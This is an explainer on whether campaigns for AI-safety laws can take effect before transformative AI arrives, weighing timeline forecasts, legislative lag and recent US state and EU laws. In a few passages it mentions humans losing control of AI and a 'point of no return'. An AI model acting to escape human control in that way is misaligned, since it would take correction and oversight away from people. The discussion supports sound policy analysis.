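# Political strategy under short AI timelines: can legislative advocacy succeed in time?

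## The argument that law will come too late

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators in several countries have tried to write laws for the most capable AI systems, and advocates have campaigned to speed those laws up, strengthen them or stop them. Some forecasters expect AI to remake the economy within a few years, but major laws often take years to pass and longer to change what companies do. If both are true, campaigning for legislation may be wasted effort, and advocates might achieve more inside AI companies or in technical research. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, have debated this argument for about four years.

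In 2016 the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser warned in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the changes business consultants call transformative fall far short of it. In an example from Holden Karnofsky, quoted in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, AI would qualify if it could do, without human help, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that itself drives such a transition. Because effects on that scale are hard to date, forecasters mostly ask about narrower milestones, such as artificial general intelligence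 (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer; superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans; and the full automation of AI research.

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches one of these milestones. The philosopher Toby Ord's 80% range for AGI runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*, a March 2026 newsletter. In conversation, people reduce the distribution to its median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to reach the milestone, and then often plan as if no other date were possible. On a short timeline, AI does all AI research by the end of 2027, on a medium one by 2035, and on a long one by 2045, though many writers use these terms more loosely.

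Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the feedback loop that drives takeoff, in which AI that can write code, and one day design whole computer systems, speeds up the work of making better AI. If AI took over most research in mid-2027 and surpassed every human scientist by the end of that year, takeoff would be fast; if surpassing them took until 2035, it would be slow. The date takeoff starts is separate from its speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for wanting AI to arrive soon and improve gradually, partly on the ground that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Legislators might agree, since a slow takeoff would let them see what they were regulating.

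Legislative advocacy is organised effort to pass, amend or block laws through lobbying, drafting, public campaigns and elections. Encode, a US nonprofit that Sneha Revanur founded, does this work. In its introduction to an interview with her, 80,000 Hours credits Encode with helping to pass AI safety laws in California and New York and with fighting off federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws.

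### From bill to enforced rule

In the US Congress, a law begins when a member introduces a bill. In the summer of 2026, for example, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal framework for AI. An advocate following the negotiations recounts in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the two had already circulated a discussion draft. Once introduced, a bill goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the session where members amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. Most bills never get past this stage. If a bill does, the chamber's leaders decide whether to give it floor time.

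A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, members can delay a vote by prolonging debate, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the majority supports. Budget bills can avoid this through a special procedure limited to taxing and spending. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

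A law seldom changes what companies do as soon as the president signs it. Congress often sets a goal and leaves the detail to a federal agency, which must hire staff, publish a proposed rule, take and answer public comments, and issue a final rule, usually with a grace period before companies must comply. Companies can also sue to stop the rule. Inspections and fines begin only after all this. Congress can shorten the process by writing duties and a start date into the statute, but doing so fixes technical details that may soon be out of date. The legislative lag is the whole period from the first serious proposal to the day companies behave differently.

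### The argument in five steps

The pessimistic argument sets that lag against the forecasts:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Laws strong enough to matter take longer than that.
3. A law that arrives after transformative AI does little.
4. So legislative advocacy pays off mainly if AI comes later.
5. So people who expect short timelines should work on something else.

The premises alone are not enough to support the two conclusions. AI may not arrive by 2028, and someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it will still gives a 60% chance that a campaign will have longer to run. The advice to work on something else also assumes that the other work would do more good if AI comes soon.

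Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, came close to defending the whole argument at the end of 2022. He was answering Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, who held that the right actions depend little on timelines. Campos put 70% on national governments having no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. He counted as strong such measures as forcing companies to cut their best models off from outside networks during training. He reasoned that politicians act on a matter like this only when their constituents care, so advocates must first move public opinion, and that a shift that large probably takes more than seven years. If AGI came before 2030, he recommended focusing on the companies themselves, since few were in the race and some already took the risks seriously. He thought coordination with national governments was more promising if AGI came later.

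Campos thought too many people worked on national policy and too few on corporate governance, though he did not tell people to abandon national policy. One reader objected that companies seldom adopt costly safeguards until a government makes them a condition of doing business. Another thought governments would be important actors just before AGI unless takeoff lasted only weeks, which makes Campos's advice depend on takeoff speed as much as on when AGI arrives.

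Four years later, his forecast looks about half right. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, well within his seven years, but both laws are much weaker than he had in mind. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage complained early in 2026 that industry lobbying had watered both down. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety policy but doesn't require the policy to be good. New York's RAISE Act also requires the policy to be detailed. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its policy.

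### Passing in time, helping, and changing the odds

Arguments that law will come too late tend to conflate whether a law can pass in time with whether it would help and whether advocacy changes its chances of passing. Campaigning for a useful law achieves nothing if the law is sure to pass anyway. But if advocates could raise a law's chances from 5% to 10%, the campaign might be well worth the effort even though the law would still probably fail.

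Recent federal experience supports the view that law will come too late. In December 2024, Brundage's *Time's Up for AI Policy* called for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Transformer's headline on the Obernolte-Trahan proposal in June 2026 was *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But the ordinary pace of legislation is a poor guide to what legislators do in an emergency. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm notes that Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, working largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier.

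Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, accepts that the lag is long but sees it as a reason to begin at once. In May 2025 he estimated that even a bill with massive support from the start might not produce working rules until October 2027, and that advocates who first had to build a mass movement would be waiting until about 2030.

Both sides can reason from the same legislative lag. Let T be the number of years until transformative AI and L the lag in years. A campaign that starts today can succeed in time only if L < T, and one that starts next year only if L + 1 < T. Suppose L is five and T is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and ten. Then today's campaign has at most a 50% chance of being in time, and next year's has at most 40%. The pessimist focuses on how low these chances are, while Green-Lowe focuses on the ten percentage points lost by waiting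 a year. If T is certain to be under three years, though, both chances are zero and starting sooner makes no difference. Green-Lowe's case therefore depends on the date being uncertain, and he treats superintelligence in 2027, 2037 or 2047 as all possible.

The premise that late laws do little rests partly on the idea that AI itself will soon take over the important work. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written in December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic advised readers that only what must happen before AGI matters, because "AGI can do the rest." Green-Lowe adds that a government will struggle to discipline companies that already run much of the economy or supply its armed forces. Both claims are more convincing for a fast takeoff than for a slow one. AI's effects also have to spread through an economy full of existing rules, and Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) treats regulation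 as a very strong reason to expect that to take longer. A law passed after the first AGI is built could still shape what companies do with it.

The policy analyst Dean Ball worries instead that law will come too soon. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, but in his interview with Robert Wiblin he warns that premature rules set a path that is hard to leave and could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent. He opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that failed in 2024, but supports its successor, SB 53. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues from the same uncertainty that government should build up its capacity to regulate now, because doing so takes a long time.

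The sharpest disagreement is over whether advocacy improves the odds at all. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) doubted that two years of campaigning had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much likelier. He argues that rules aimed at future systems are unpopular because they impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later. Warnings that go beyond the evidence also reduce trust, and he cites decision-makers who came away from early advocacy with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. In addition, the opponents of SB 1047 now know one another and know which attacks work. Leicht would have put the effort into government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which could build expertise and credibility for the next policy window, the short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

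Green-Lowe answers that the opposition was always there and that any serious bill will provoke it, whenever it comes, because the large technology companies already keep hundreds of lobbyists in Washington. Leicht's alternative has had trouble too, since the US institute had a narrower mission by spring 2026, as gabsherm notes. Leicht also concedes that his case weakens if AI's dangers arrive in a sudden jump without warning, and that advocates who believed 2022 to 2024 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. His advice to wait assumes there will be a later opportunity, so it offers little to someone who holds the pessimistic argument because they expect very short timelines.

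Others who expect AI soon reject the fifth step outright. Policy insiders say that Congress is broken, or that nothing happens in an election year, and Brundage calls this talk a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Enough about AI timelines* urges readers to choose work that holds up on any timeline and to call their representatives. The argument also doesn't seem to have persuaded most of the field's leaders. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

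Jurkovic is the most telling case because his timelines are so short. In late 2026, he put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and judged that most nontechnical safety workers were pursuing plans unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months. The alternatives he recommends include lobbying California for a law or executive order that would slow or pause AI development within that time, and pressing the AI companies directly. He recommends lobbying Washington only if a major incident happens first. Even the California plan leaves little time, because an ordinary statute there takes effect in the January after it passes, though an executive order would not have to wait until then.

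## Which date a law has to beat

The argument's first premise is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Published forecasts differ by more than two decades, partly because forecasters are dating different milestones. A legislator needs a somewhat different date, the last day on which a new law could still change what happens.

### What the forecasts date

The best-known short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The forecasts mostly give dates for three milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman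 AI Researcher as AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This second milestone is close to the full automation of AI research, whose timing separates short, medium and long timelines. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The longest timelines here are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It asked them about AGI, defined as AI on commercial sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

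| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Median mid 2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Median mid 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
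| AGI | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Much of the spread of dates in the table comes from forecasting different milestones. The experts who chose 2050 for AGI also gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters chose 2028 for that second milestone. The experts' two dates were about 20 years apart in the same survey, though both milestones might be reported as "advanced AI". Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who define an Automated Coder the same way, gave dates for it that were only two years apart.

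Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. TED-AI has to be more skilled than the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, or roughly 20% overall. The panel's AGI must also be affordable and on sale, but that requirement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade.

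The panel also answered without the evidence that later led the AI Futures group to change its forecasts. Even then, the progress it predicted for the near term looked too slow. The experts expected AI to reliably complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. It spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending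 on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's finding to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now every member of the team expects one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

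Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt them. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. He calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times faster.

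His main objection is to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but did not test whether an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that outdoes experts in law, medicine or management, where useful data may be slow to collect. Most people with long timelines doubt this step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about TED-AI. There is a similar gap one step earlier, as Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, because coding is only one part of AI research and messier parts could lag behind it by many years.

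The forecasters' repeated revisions are another reason for caution. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April, faster progress on coding tasks had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August the group moved its dates slightly closer again. It had estimated the Automated Coder's date in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can finish, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The three results were so close that Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in them, but three months later the whole team revised its forecasts sharply.

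Other people's forecasts have shifted in the same directions. Of the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), only one moved their AGI estimate earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised their estimate between January and April 2026 did so.

The first premise still holds, because it is only that transformative AI may come soon. How much a campaigner should rely on it is far less settled. A campaigner may have a year by the AI Futures team's forecast, but probably has decades by that of the institute's panel.

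### Planning on a spread of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines. He says informed people disagree so much that nobody is justified in holding to a narrow range of years. Anyone who did would have to think it very unlikely that equally informed people who disagree with them see things more clearly. His own range is very wide, with a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

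Ord adds that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When he wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord converts this forecast into probabilities for each US presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A plan for only the most likely term would have ignored nearly two-thirds of the probability.

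Kokotajlo's November revision puts far more weight on 2027, so those particular numbers are out of date. The revision still partly supports a broad distribution, because a model that gave less than 4% to something its makers soon believed had happened was too confident. They could now be too confident in the other direction. But a broad distribution can still shift with new evidence. Disagreement among experts is a good reason for uncertainty when they have all seen the same evidence, and the institute's panel had not seen METR's. Anyone who kept Ord's exact percentages after November would need a reason to think the new evidence worthless.

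Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't plan as though it won't erupt just because that is more likely. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord expects it to last until the events are upon us, when there will be time only for knee-jerk responses.

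For someone drafting a bill, the later dates matter as well as the early ones. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president and the leading companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, and public opinion about AI may be very different. A statute that names today's technical methods, or depends on the goodwill of today's officials, may not last until then.

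### The last useful date

The simple calculation in the previous section compared the legislative lag, L, with T, the time until transformative AI. It is better to compare L with D, the time until the last day on which a law could take effect and still change the decisions it is meant to govern. A campaign can succeed in time only if L < D. D can be shorter or longer than T, and it differs from one law to another, so even with a perfect forecast of transformative AI, a legislature would not know how long it has.

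For rules on how companies build AI, D may well be shorter, because companies use their newest models internally before the public knows much about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so nothing irreversible had necessarily happened. But a legislature waiting for public evidence that a company had crossed that threshold would have waited just over 16 weeks.

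Anthropic has a higher threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Before its stock market listing, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. A law that takes effect when a company meets such a threshold therefore depends heavily on who decides whether the company has met it.

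Some steps can't be undone. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A US security law passed afterwards could not recover either. A loss of political power can also be permanent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that fully automated armies would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and so could let a government entrench itself. A law limiting that government's power would then need its consent.

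Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six things people may be timing when they talk about timelines. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity could pass this point in 2027, but that this is unlikely. He rejects any plan that needs longer than that to work, as well as any plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027.

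D can also fall well after transformative AI arrives. If takeoff is slow and governments keep control, they will still have to decide who may own the most capable systems, what those systems may do and how to share the gains. So a post in the newsletter Multiplier proposes dating the important decisions instead of the technology. It draws on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. He expects the decisions that matter most to come noticeably later, with about 15% of their total importance falling before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that.

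Suppose a campaign that starts in January 2027 could get a law into force by January 2029, while a campaign that waits for the next president could do so only by January 2033. By Greenblatt's estimates of importance, the first law would be in force for 85% of what matters and the second for 60%. Waiting would lose 25 percentage points, which is serious, but the later law would still cover most of what matters. An advocate who treated his median of March 2031 as a deadline would conclude that the first law arrives 26 months early and the second 22 months too late. That advocate would see the second campaign as worthless and overlook the 15% that even the first law would miss.

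These figures are rough averages over many possible futures. If humans lose control of AI in 2028, a law that starts in 2029 is worth nothing, even if in other futures many important decisions come later. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures team's November forecast should also assign much more of the importance to the years before 2029. The shares cover decisions about AI in general, but individual laws differ. A rule requiring tests before a company uses a new model in its own research would mostly govern early decisions, while a law on taxing AI profits would mostly govern late ones. The *Multiplier* post also gives extra weight to early years when choosing what to work on, but that weight concerns the value of an advocate's effort and does not change which decisions a law arrives in time to affect.

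Laws can also delay the date they have to beat. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out the effect of any rule that slows development. If a state delayed the largest training runs by a year, Congress might gain most of a year to pass something better. Transparency laws would not give Congress that time, because they don't slow development.

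### Anthropic's eighteen months

Advocates sometimes turn an uncertain date into a public deadline. On 31 October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called on governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." Anthropic feared that delay would lead to hasty rules that held back progress without preventing harm.

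Anthropic based its warning on how quickly models were improving. In a year, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, had risen from about 2% to 49%. In 2023 the company had warned that within two to three years models might pose real risks by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. It now thought those risks were substantially closer. It wanted laws that would make companies publish their safety policies and test results, provide some way to check them, and encourage companies to adopt policies that worked. It doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it proposed state laws as a fallback.

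The eighteen months in Anthropic's warning ended on 30 April 2026. By then California and New York had enacted their safety laws, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. Amodei also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as passed in early 2026. The European Union had adopted its AI Act before the warning. Anthropic had been right about Congress. The California and New York laws only partly met its requests, since neither requires outside checks.

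The warning was a good forecast of danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Amodei considers proof that the most capable systems pose real risks to cybersecurity. The announcement came just within the eighteen months, and within the range Anthropic had given in 2023.

It did worse as a deadline for lawmakers. In June 2026, soon after the period ended, Amodei wrote that many policymakers were becoming more open to action. He asked for much more than Anthropic had in 2024, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that transparency alone was not enough for advanced AI. Neither proposal would make sense if the chance to legislate had vanished in April. The delay may still have done harm, and Amodei worries that governments'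 early actions are at least a year behind the technology. The time to prevent cyber risks in advance had largely passed, but some remained for the biological risks and loss of control that he expects next.

A single episode can't show whether such deadlines are usually false, partly because nobody can observe what an earlier federal law would have prevented. Anthropic also never said what event would show that the window had closed. Greenblatt raised a similar problem with the company's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, he had to work out a definition precise enough to test before giving the prediction about a 6% chance.

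Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. Advocates would run less risk by naming the decision they want a law to govern, such as a company's first use of AI to run its research without human supervision. Legislators could then tell whether a law had come too late.

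## How long laws take in ordinary times

The pessimistic argument depends on a second premise, that legislators can't get a strong enough law into force before transformative AI arrives. The legislative lag has four parts: the time from the first serious proposal to a bill's introduction, from introduction to enactment, from enactment to the day the law's duties begin, and from that day to enforcement. A law can move quickly through one part and stall in the next.

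### How often Washington changes anything

In the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 became law. That rate, less than 2%, understates a serious campaign's chances, because members introduce many bills only to make a point, several may introduce rival bills on one subject, and leaders often fold small bills into a large one. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so every bill that passes does so within two years of its introduction. A campaign can take longer, because similar bills may fail in earlier Congresses first. Supporters of farm trade with Cuba, for example, reintroduced their legislation in every Congress from 2001 to 2007 and never came close to passing it.

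For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues, including trade with Cuba, across two Congresses, or about four years. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosures, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue to have crossed their desk. This method picked up obscure issues, such as what a public health programme pays social workers in nursing homes, as well as famous ones. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials to learn who wanted what.

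After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 17. After four years, the counts were 58, 13 and 27. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, but on only 15% of the remaining ones (10 of 68) in the next two. It probably changed first on the easier issues, so someone planning a four-year campaign can't assume its odds are double those of a two-year one.

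Even these odds overstate a new campaign's chances. On 67 of the 98 issues, advocates were already at work before the first two-year cycle began, so the researchers missed the early part of those campaigns. They also counted changes that agencies and presidents made without Congress. For example, when Congress dropped a provision on cheap AIDS drugs for Africa from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

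When change did come, it was usually large. Baumgartner and colleagues reason that, because attention is scarce in Washington, leaders who have made the effort to reopen a subject have little reason to make only minor changes. All ten issues on which policy first changed in the second two years saw significant change. On this evidence, advocates of a strong federal law need not assume they will have to pass a series of weak ones first.

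Money predicted success less well than most people assume. The researchers compared each side's resources, including its lobbyists, campaign contributions and members, with those of its opponents. In their statistical model, a side that wanted change had a 17% chance of at least modest success within two years if it was at the 20th percentile of relative resources, and a 32% chance if it was at the 80th. They found no significant effect over four years. Rich groups tend to attract rich opponents and often share a side with poor allies, so only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Among those 19, policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where the much richer side wanted change and on 1 of the 7 where it did not.

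The hundreds of technology lobbyists Green-Lowe describes can therefore be overcome, but they have the easier job, because at the federal level they can often win by keeping things as they are. Alliances help their opponents. Business beat labour unions on 9 of the 11 issues where they were opposed, but won only 9 of 16 against citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations.

The administration's position mattered more than any budget. The estimated chance that policy would change within two years was 6% when the administration was defending existing policy and 24% when it was not. When the administration pushed for change, the chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88% to 29%. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, so their push may not have caused all of that drop. Still, advocates who want a federal AI law probably have to win over the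 current administration or wait until January 2029 for the next one.

A campaign that wins new rules just before a change of government can also see them revoked before they take effect. Labour unions campaigned for many years for federal rules to protect workers from physical strain, and the Clinton administration issued them after the election of November 2000. Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office, before they had gone into effect.

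### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, suggested a law on AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed one in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in December 2023 and signed the AI Act in June 2024. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025.

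The largest set of duties covers high-risk uses, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Companies originally had to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the current deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, a delay of 12 months.

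The EU postponed its deadline because companies would have had to meet duties that nobody had yet spelled out. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that European bodies had not finished the technical standards, the system for assessing compliance or the official guidelines. The EU had set the deadline in 2024 on the assumption that this work would be done in time.

Postponing the duties required a separate law, which the EU needed about eight months to put in place, compared with more than three years to pass the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June 2026, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) dates the governments' final approval to 29 June. The postponement took effect on 27 July,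 six days before the old deadline. If legislators had done nothing, unworkable duties would have begun. A typical AI safety bill has no such deadline, because companies can carry on as before if legislators do nothing.

The lag between the Commission's proposal and the first high-risk duties is now six years and seven months, and more than seven years for AI inside products. Enforcement may take longer still because it depends on national authorities, which gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but only in countries that have set them up.

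The act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to a campaigner with a short timeline. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for such models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Legislators added some during the negotiations, and Leicht identifies their inclusion as the main goal of AI safety advocates in Europe. The rules took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and a year later the Commission could fine companies for breaking them. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the postponement rolled back nothing already in force, so it did not affect these rules.

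These advocates saved time by amending a bill that was already under consideration, but this hurt them politically. The act also contained many concessions to other campaigners, which right-wing parties and industry disliked. When it nearly failed at the last minute, safety advocates had to defend all of it, and Leicht thinks they will struggle to separate themselves from the act's reputation.

### California, New York and Illinois

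California came close to a strong law very quickly. State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. From January 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

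Both chambers had passed the bill by the end of August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener had made substantial concessions, but Leicht observes that the bill's loudest critics, in industry and among academics who favour open-source AI, mostly remained just as opposed.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes as a pared-back successor. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and protect staff who report dangers. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of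 their models, according to the National Law Review. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53's main duties began on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it. But according to Kilpatrick (2025), the state's own anonymised reports on what it has learned begin only in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats several basic choices as still open more than a year after it became law, including how detailed companies' safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

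New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill because it imposed broad duties without enough detail. She got legislators to agree to amend it. The main changes, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), were lower penalties, a new oversight office and a revenue threshold of $500 million, which limits the law to the biggest companies. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and companies must comply with the law from 1 January 2027.

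The final RAISE Act resembles SB 53, with two additions that could matter later. The new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, including reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature, and the companies it oversees will pay for the office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the original bill would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but that legislators had removed this requirement in an earlier amendment.

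Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Legislators took much of the text from California and New York, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but they also required large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Starting in January 2027, companies must file disclosures with the state and protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirements to publish a safety plan and undergo audits take effect in January 2028.

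### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has been in force long enough to test. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied and blamed ambiguous wording in its own safety policy. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

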